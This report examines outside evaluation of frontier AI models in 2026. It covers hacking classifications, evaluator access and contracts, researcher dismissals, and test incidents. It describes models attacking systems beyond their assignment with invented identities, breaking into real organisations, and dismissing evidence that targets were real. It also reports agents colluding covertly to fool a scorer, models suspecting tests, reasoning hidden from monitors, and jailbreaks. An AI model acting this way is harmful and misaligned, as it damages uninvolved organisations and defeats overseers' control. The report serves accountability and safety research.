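OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking capability but below Critical. The main test it used to rule out Critical was its own, in which the model worked for days on widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Sol found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but never produced a complete working exploit.

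Irregular and AISI reached compatible conclusions using their own tests, which makes their findings useful corroboration. Irregular found Sol about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, or slightly better, and still limited against hardened targets. In AISI's tests, Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had already given it access to the network and told it to attack. A successful attack on a hardened target in either group's tests would have made OpenAI's classification hard to defend.

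In July the outside evaluator Irregular reported that Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges in FrontierCyber, its test on real products, or about 10%. Irregular later retested Sol on a larger set of challenges to compare it with GPT-6 Astra, and Sol solved 34 of 226, or 15%. Its success rate on the challenges labelled Hard rose from 5% to 17%. Neither result would make Sol Critical, but someone relying on the July figures would have underestimated Sol's capability.

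Outside evidence contributed much less to the self-improvement classification. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below High, but METR had judged only that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. The classification therefore rested on OpenAI's own tests, although the card's summary of METR's work might lead a hurried reader to think METR had endorsed it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 instead of releasing it to the public. In the same month, AISI reported that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones.

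AISI's result supports the restriction but doesn't show that AISI caused it, because Anthropic had tested the model itself and had its own reasons to act. The result and the restriction were announced in the same month, which isn't enough to establish whether Anthropic knew of the result before it decided on the restriction, or whether the result influenced that decision.

AISI's corroboration was still valuable, partly because a company can gain publicity by calling its product too powerful to sell. If AISI had found Mythos Preview no better than Claude Opus 4.6, sceptics would have had good reason to see the restriction as marketing.

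### Why OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case, because OpenAI announced each step over about four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and assessments by unnamed experts. It said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, so most of the outside testing was still to come.

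Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also attributed the decision to internal evaluations. It reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the company had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, including in training.

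The other reason for caution was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI named that incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that had made stronger safeguards urgent. OpenAI had paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident, and it held back one large training run until 28 August. These were the most expensive safety decisions in the episode, and OpenAI attributed neither to an outside evaluator's report.

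### The Critical classification and the limits on access

On 1 September OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the public test of turning known browser flaws into exploits. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because Astra seemed to have memorised some old flaws from its training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but succeeded with one it recalled from the following year. OpenAI built a newer test set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

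The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, although the experts later found that this version lacked some of the usual defences. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

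Irregular is the only outside group that OpenAI lists among its evidence on Astra's hacking ability. It found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so its results alone would have pointed to a classification below Critical.

OpenAI acted on its own evidence, which was more worrying than the outside evidence. This counts against the suspicion that developers bring in outsiders mainly to excuse a lenient classification. It also means OpenAI's classification did not depend on outside evidence. The clearest independent support for it, AISI's Zero Energy result, became public only on 1 December.

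The classification led OpenAI to restrict Astra's use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that when OpenAI's systems flagged an action, ChatGPT users might have to review it, while tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. OpenAI offered advanced hacking work only to a small group of testers at first, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI found that under ordinary settings Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build an exploit that proves a flaw is real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Outside testers may have helped OpenAI check these limits, but OpenAI imposed them because of a classification that rested mostly on internal evidence.

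### What outsiders had told OpenAI before release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In the system card it published that day, OpenAI reported these outside tests:

- Irregular tested its hacking ability.
- AISI tested whether it would attack targets outside its assignment or sabotage safety research, and how well a monitor could follow its reasoning.
- Apollo Research tested for deception and sabotage. It had three days, and on only two of them could it run the model at high volume.
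- SecureBio tested biological capability and some of the biological safeguards.
- Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether hidden instructions in outside content could hijack the model. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

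AISI had broken GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards in every round, but OpenAI's card does not report an equivalent AISI test of Astra's. The four private organisations' result is good news, but it would be more convincing alongside a result from AISI, which has the best record of finding universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's own search had found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits. OpenAI then blocked them, but they show that the safeguards could be broken.

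OpenAI also listed no outside test of AI self-improvement. It placed Astra below High using internal evaluations, such as one in which the model solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, a score below the warning level OpenAI had set. The classification may have been correct, but the card includes no published outside result that supports it. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High about two months later, so the earlier model may have been close enough to the threshold for an outside test to be useful.

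### The simulated attacks

AISI's most worrying finding was that, in simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes tried without being asked to plant malicious code in open-source software outside the exercise. This is a form of supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. To get the code accepted, Astra invented identities and first contributed useful work to build trust with the project. The exercises were difficult, earlier attempts at them had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so Astra could not reach any real system.

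OpenAI reported that Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often asked the user for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

AISI published further results on 28 September. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that, without OpenAI's automatic filters for hacking, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier 12% figure and the 29.2% figure must come from different runs or ways of counting, so the increase doesn't show that Astra's behaviour got worse during September.

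The comparison between the two models was the more important addition. OpenAI's card gave no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and its overview described Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". OpenAI had good evidence for this from its own tests. In one, it gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks alongside a tempting but forbidden target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

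In AISI's test, Astra was more than four times as likely as its predecessor to go beyond its assignment, though a reader of the card would reasonably have concluded that it was less likely. It is unclear whether OpenAI had AISI's comparison before release, but it had the basic finding, because it published the 60 cases on launch day.

Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI's test had two planted services, while AISI gave the models access to what looked like the whole internet. Astra may therefore have learned to leave a nearby forbidden target alone without learning to stay inside an unstated boundary.

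Astra may also have known that the internet in AISI's test was simulated. It often considered the possibility and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The finding would be much less alarming if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that the environment was simulated. But AISI pointed out that in earlier real incidents, models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their instructions. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

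OpenAI did release Astra with a safeguard that suits the problem. A monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions while it uses tools, and can pause or end a task that appears to go beyond what the user wanted. But OpenAI had announced the monitor on 1 September, and said it had modelled it on the one it used internally, without crediting AISI.

Other outside findings gave reasons to doubt both that monitor and the model's apparent good behaviour. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could also solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes. Both abilities could help a model hide its intentions from anyone reading its reasoning. AISI ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent. Its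 findings confirmed a weakness that OpenAI had already found in its own tests and admitted.

OpenAI answered that good alignment was the main protection and monitoring an additional one. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, Apollo found signs that Astra suspected a test. Apollo therefore believed that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Neither protection had strong independent support when OpenAI released the model.

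The release can still be defended. The attacks in AISI's tests almost disappeared when the instructions were clear, ordinary users would have the hacking filters on, and OpenAI's evidence from realistic coding work favoured Astra. But the committee's reasoning about the AISI result is not public. The visible effect was that OpenAI disclosed an unflattering finding in its own card. On 9 September it also revised the alignment section to stress that a model with no failures in a test might still fail elsewhere. It did not say who or what had prompted the change.

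### GPT-6.2 Astra in November

GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's Zero Energy range only days before OpenAI released the model. The result could hardly have changed the model's hacking classification, because OpenAI had already placed the earlier Astra at Critical, its highest level. Irregular found no improvement in hacking, but that would not have justified a lower classification either.

The High rating for self-improvement in OpenAI's November system card required only stronger security, and OpenAI had already tightened Astra's security because of its hacking ability. The new rating was important, but an outsider who successfully disputed it might have changed few of the safeguards.

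At this level, evaluators can influence a decision more by testing whether the safeguards work than by measuring capability again. Another high capability score gives the developer little to act on unless it shows that the model is more capable than the safeguards were designed to handle.

### Does outside testing only confirm decisions?

OpenAI's own description of third-party assessments gives some support to the charge that outside testing mostly confirms decisions already made. In 2025 it defined them as ways to "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. The timing of Astra's release also supports the charge. On 1 September OpenAI already believed the safeguards were sufficient for release, while its own latest round of red teaming was still under way. There is no public evidence that an outside result changed a model's classification or stopped a release in any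 of these cases.

OpenAI says that outside tests inform its decisions and protect it from convincing itself that it is right. The gpt-oss review and the jailbreaks support this, since in both cases outsiders found faults that OpenAI had missed, and OpenAI made a specific change in response.

The two accounts fit different kinds of decision. Engineers can often fix a jailbreak without delaying the launch, but acting on a finding about the model's capability or behaviour may mean delaying the launch or retraining the model. Outside findings have had the clearest effects when they were easy to act on. OpenAI did delay Astra, but because of its own tests and a real incident.

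Corroboration can still be useful, and an outside test could still change a classification. If outsiders would contradict the developer on one release in ten, the chance of seeing no contradiction over five releases is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a handful of agreements would be unsurprising even if the check worked. Developers may also test more carefully because they know that outsiders will look, and a system card would not show that influence.

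Developers could make the question much easier to answer by having an internal committee record its provisional classification before it reads the outside results, then publish what changed afterwards and when each result arrived. Without those disclosures, we can only sort the findings in the table by effects visible from outside.

| Visible effect | Model | Outside finding | Evidence that the finding caused it |
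|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a method | gpt-oss | Reviewers found gaps in the retraining experiment | Strong: OpenAI credits the reviewers |
| Changed a safeguard | GPT-5.5 | AISI found a universal jailbreak | Strong, though AISI could not verify the final fix |
| Changed a safeguard | GPT-5.6 | AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round | Strong for the attacks it reported; AISI expected more |
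| Corroborated a classification | GPT-5.6 Sol, hacking | Irregular and AISI found results consistent with High but below Critical | Weak: OpenAI ruled out Critical mainly with its own test |
| Corroborated a weaker claim than the classification | GPT-5.6 Sol, self-improvement | METR judged that the model would not fully automate AI research | Weak: OpenAI's claim was that the model was below High |
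| Corroborated a restriction | Claude Mythos Preview | AISI saw a model complete The Last Ones for the first time | Weak: Anthropic had its own tests |
| Partly corroborated a classification | GPT-6 Astra, hacking | Irregular found a large improvement but no success on fully hardened targets | Weak: OpenAI's own tests gave stronger grounds for Critical |
| No visible effect on release | GPT-6 Astra, behaviour | AISI saw simulated attacks on targets outside the assignment | None: OpenAI disclosed the finding but attributed no safeguard to it |
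| No visible effect | GPT-6.2 Astra, hacking | AISI saw it take over Zero Energy in all 12 attempts | None: the earlier Astra was already at the highest level |

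## What may evaluators see, publish and be paid?

An outside evaluator can vouch only for what the developer lets it examine. If it can only put questions to a finished model, it can't tell whether the training encouraged bad behaviour. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to do the work.

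### Three levels of access

The table also includes the public interface, which ranks below AL1, and company records, which the three levels mostly leave out.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, as customers use it | What the product does with its safeguards on |
| AL1, black box | The model before release, including a helpful-only version, its raw reasoning and the option of switching off filters; brief information about training and safeguards | That it looked for obvious dangers, and what it found |
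| AL2, grey box | Also the ability to retrain the model, the probabilities behind its answers, the filters' verdicts and a detailed account of the developer's own tests | That it made a serious attempt to draw out hidden abilities and defeat the safeguards |
| AL3, white box | Also the model's internal workings, the filters themselves, the make-up of the training data and the developer's full test reports | Whether the developer's own results hold up, and whether the model's internals show signs of a hidden ability |
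| Company records | Figures on staff and computing power, incident reports, data on internal use of AI | How the company uses its models and how fast its research is moving |

AL1 gives an evaluator more than the term "black box" suggests. With a helpful-only version of the model and its raw reasoning, the evaluator can usually tell whether the model failed at a task or declined it. METR had roughly this access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 suits minor updates and low-risk models, because an evaluator who can only sample answers sees a tiny part of what a model might do.

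At AL2 the evaluator can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 10,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, whereas one with log-probabilities can calculate its probability directly. This works only for answers the evaluator can write down in advance, so it helps less with a long hacking task that a model could complete in too many ways to list. For those tasks, being able to retrain the model is more useful. Retraining also worked best against sandbagging in the experiment by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic.

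AL3 is for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluator's result. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a model with private weights. The evidence for its benefits came from models anyone can download.

More of one kind of access rarely makes up for a lack of another. For example, a complete list of the training data won't reveal a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger), which is much easier to find with access to the model's internals.

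Developers have reasons to limit what evaluators see. An evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's design, such as its size. Notes on how to defeat the safeguards would help an attacker if they leaked, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, having evaluators work on site, and giving them temporary accounts that log what they do. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach". OpenAI had provided part of that access by July 2026, when it let AISI see its filters' verdicts on GPT-5.6 in real time.

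Practice falls furthest short on the time evaluators get. All three levels assume at least 20 business days, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most in 2025, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. In that time an evaluator can run its existing tests, but can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

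Company records take even longer to review. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the Hugging Face incident were first given two days on site at OpenAI, later extended to six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

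### OpenAI's right of approval

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. Under these terms, an evaluator may use its results for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information, and has OpenAI's prior written approval.

In the excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, "confidential information" covers nearly everything an evaluator would want to report, including unreleased models, their outputs, anything the evaluator discovers by using them, and the terms of the contract. The restriction loosens once OpenAI releases the model, because the definition depends on what is public on the proposed date of publication. But developers don't normally release helpful-only versions or checkpoints saved during training, so results from those would stay confidential. These results often reveal the most about what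 a model could do without safeguards. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both are good reasons for a developer to read a draft, because a report on a hacking test might describe a way past the safeguards, and an evaluator who misunderstood how the developer set up the model could publish a serious mistake.

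However, neither reason requires a veto, and the excerpts put no limit on the grounds for refusing approval. As worded, they would let OpenAI block a report because it disliked the conclusion. OpenAI did approve METR's unflattering account of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, which is some evidence that it doesn't use the power this way. But readers see only the reports that OpenAI approved, so they can't tell whether it blocked any others. The excerpts are also only illustrations, and individual evaluators may have signed different terms.

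### A report without a company veto

METR tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. It assessed four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) rather than a single model about to be released, to find out whether AI agents working inside them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

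Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and showed the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the text.

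METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises outside tests of internal monitoring. In those tests, the monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it could be fooled.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR wrote that this had removed some interesting supporting detail but, except where the report said otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions. A company could withdraw from the exercise without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. If METR repeated the exercise on these terms, a company that disliked the emerging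 evidence could withdraw without readers ever knowing it had taken part.

The companies also had some influence over what METR could ask, according to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by one of the people who ran the exercise. Every question needed an obvious link to the risk of misaligned AI. METR could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that humans can't read (all four companies said theirs did not), but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of how the company trained them. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of getting the blueprints.

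For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss the companies' information. When they could talk to a wider group, considerations came up that they had missed. Confidentiality therefore affected the quality of the analysis as well as what the public could read. METR had much deeper access for its November assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic then redacted most of the key evidence.

### Who pays the evaluators

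OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with credits for using its models, though some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result, but an evaluator that relies on such contracts for income may still worry about getting the next one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

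METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and none for its work at Anthropic beyond free use of the models. It relies on donors instead, and can clearly afford to turn down a fee. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years.

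Few evaluators could copy this, and even METR, with fewer than 50 full-time staff, is small compared with the companies it examines. Anthropic has said that pooled or government sources should eventually fund independent evaluation. That would be better than either fees or donations, because an evaluator's income would no longer depend on a developer's goodwill.

### Dependence on access

Even with donations, METR relies on AI companies for access to their unreleased models. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies and that this had affected its judgement. This dependence was one reason METR let them withdraw silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and tried not to invite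 comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is defensible on its own, but together they make the report more favourable to the companies. METR made them without taking money from any company. A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

That was probably true in the spring of 2026. By autumn the developers needed evaluators more, because they had publicly promised to let them in. OpenAI also chose METR again in November, after METR had helped to reveal the scale of the Hugging Face attack, so METR did not lose its access over a critical report. But developers still decide how much access to give, and narrowing an agreement is less conspicuous than ending the relationship.

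### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

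The same month, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty would test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fee, but Anthropic can still decide whether to hire it again. In October, CNBC reported that Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits, which planned to use their own money to try out "elements" of embedded evaluation.

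### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 8 October three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that OpenAI had fired them the week before. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response.

Both men linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, and only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed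 the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI said it had fired all three employees for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An internal memo said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

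Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this dispute on the public evidence. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, possibly for legal reasons. Its statement implies that contact with an evaluator was part of the matter, so the dispute is mainly about whether that contact broke a reasonable rule and whether OpenAI used the rule as a pretext.

The dismissals could make outside evaluation harder even if they were justified. An evaluator who doesn't know what a company keeps in its files depends on employees to point out what is missing. Balesni said some former colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a letter in which the three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI's leaders to keep the company's promise on embedded assessors and to set out clearly how staff may work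 with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

### What OpenAI's assessors may do

OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and their terms differ considerably. They are METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | Task | Notable limits |
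|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; can interview only approved employees freely |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not yet settled |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
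| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of this access is unusually deep. OpenAI says assessors can see source code and training checkpoints where their work requires it. Goodfire's work on model internals resembles the white-box access that, as of January, no outsider had piloted. But Goodfire's role is the least independent of the four, and Mowshowitz compared it to contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused.

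Apollo's publication terms are better than those in the 2025 contract excerpts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publicly explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

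The rules on talking to staff are much tighter. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Requiring confirmation protects readers from rumours, since an employee may be mistaken. But under these rules employees can't report a problem confidentially through Apollo, and after October few would want to try. The rules do at least make clear what staff are allowed to do, as the dismissed researchers had asked.

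All three of those researchers said the arrangement would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. Balesni recalled that, in the week he left, outside assessors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company had the final say over much of what the assessors could investigate.

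OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It can fairly call this a pilot, but not employee-like access, and it acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. ITPro quoted OpenAI linking the programme to the voluntary White House accord on AI safety that it signed in September. According to Mowshowitz, the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier and more ambitious pledge.

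The first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards. They won't measure how well OpenAI's models can hack, nor will they estimate research speed at OpenAI, as METR did at Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which may come closer because Transluce would receive information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

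## What happens when the tests themselves cause harm?

An evaluator can measure a model's full hacking ability only with its misuse filters off. Sometimes the evaluator also connects the model to the internet, because real attackers find their tools there. A capable model in those conditions can attack real systems as well as simulated ones. In 2026 this happened in tests run by AISI, Irregular and OpenAI, for a different reason each time.

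### AISI left the internet on deliberately

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an older one. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on someone being vigilant.

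AISI had turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools, so no model had to escape from its test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters, as it usually did in hacking tests. Its instructions named some systems as out of bounds but, as OpenAI noted, did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. This mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

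AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on the fourth day, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself live. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and conceded that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds (21%), compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These percentages are a poor basis for comparing the two models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed. Most of the 19 out-of-bounds actions also came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

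### Irregular left it on by mistake

Irregular's tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and according to their instructions the models had no access to it, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one scenario, Irregular had invented a company whose name also belonged to a real website, and models from several developers attacked the website, believing it was their target.

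The table includes confirmations by Meta and Google collected by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*.

| Developer | What its models did in Irregular's tests | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents, the earliest in January 2026 | Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September |
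| OpenAI | Exploited the website that shared the fictional target's name | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI disclosed it on 4 August |
| Meta | Exploited a security flaw at another company | Meta confirmed it on 5 August, after a press report |
| Google | Broke into three companies' systems in May, stopping each time on realising that the company was real | Google knew in July but confirmed it only in September, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked |

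OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs had breached three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then got further into that company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic disclosed the breaches, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

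In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement six weeks later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It probably would have, but a model that explains away signs that the systems are real will also be dangerous in the next poorly isolated environment.

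Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such runs make up fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that the problem usually appears hundreds of turns in. But Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 has a 39% chance of containing at least one such run. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and a reviewer who reads a random tenth of them has a 90% chance of missing a single bad run.

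Anthropic's larger search was also incomplete, as it missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The missed incident is a reason for some caution about METR (2026), which reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

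Irregular's public account was much less detailed than AISI's. Irregular did not say how many incidents had occurred, and argued that the developers' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because they had the same underlying cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with the same cause are still separate incidents. He is right, and the count matters to the organisations that were attacked, none of which had agreed to take part in a test.

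### Outsiders as investigators at OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI's own testing, and its models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. No outside evaluator ran the test. Outsiders later investigated what the agents had done and why, which is a different job from measuring what a model can do.

The investigators were two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

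Many of these agents had received hacking tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they set out to fool the automated scorer instead. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about this check, which, as the investigators understand it, OpenAI never implemented.

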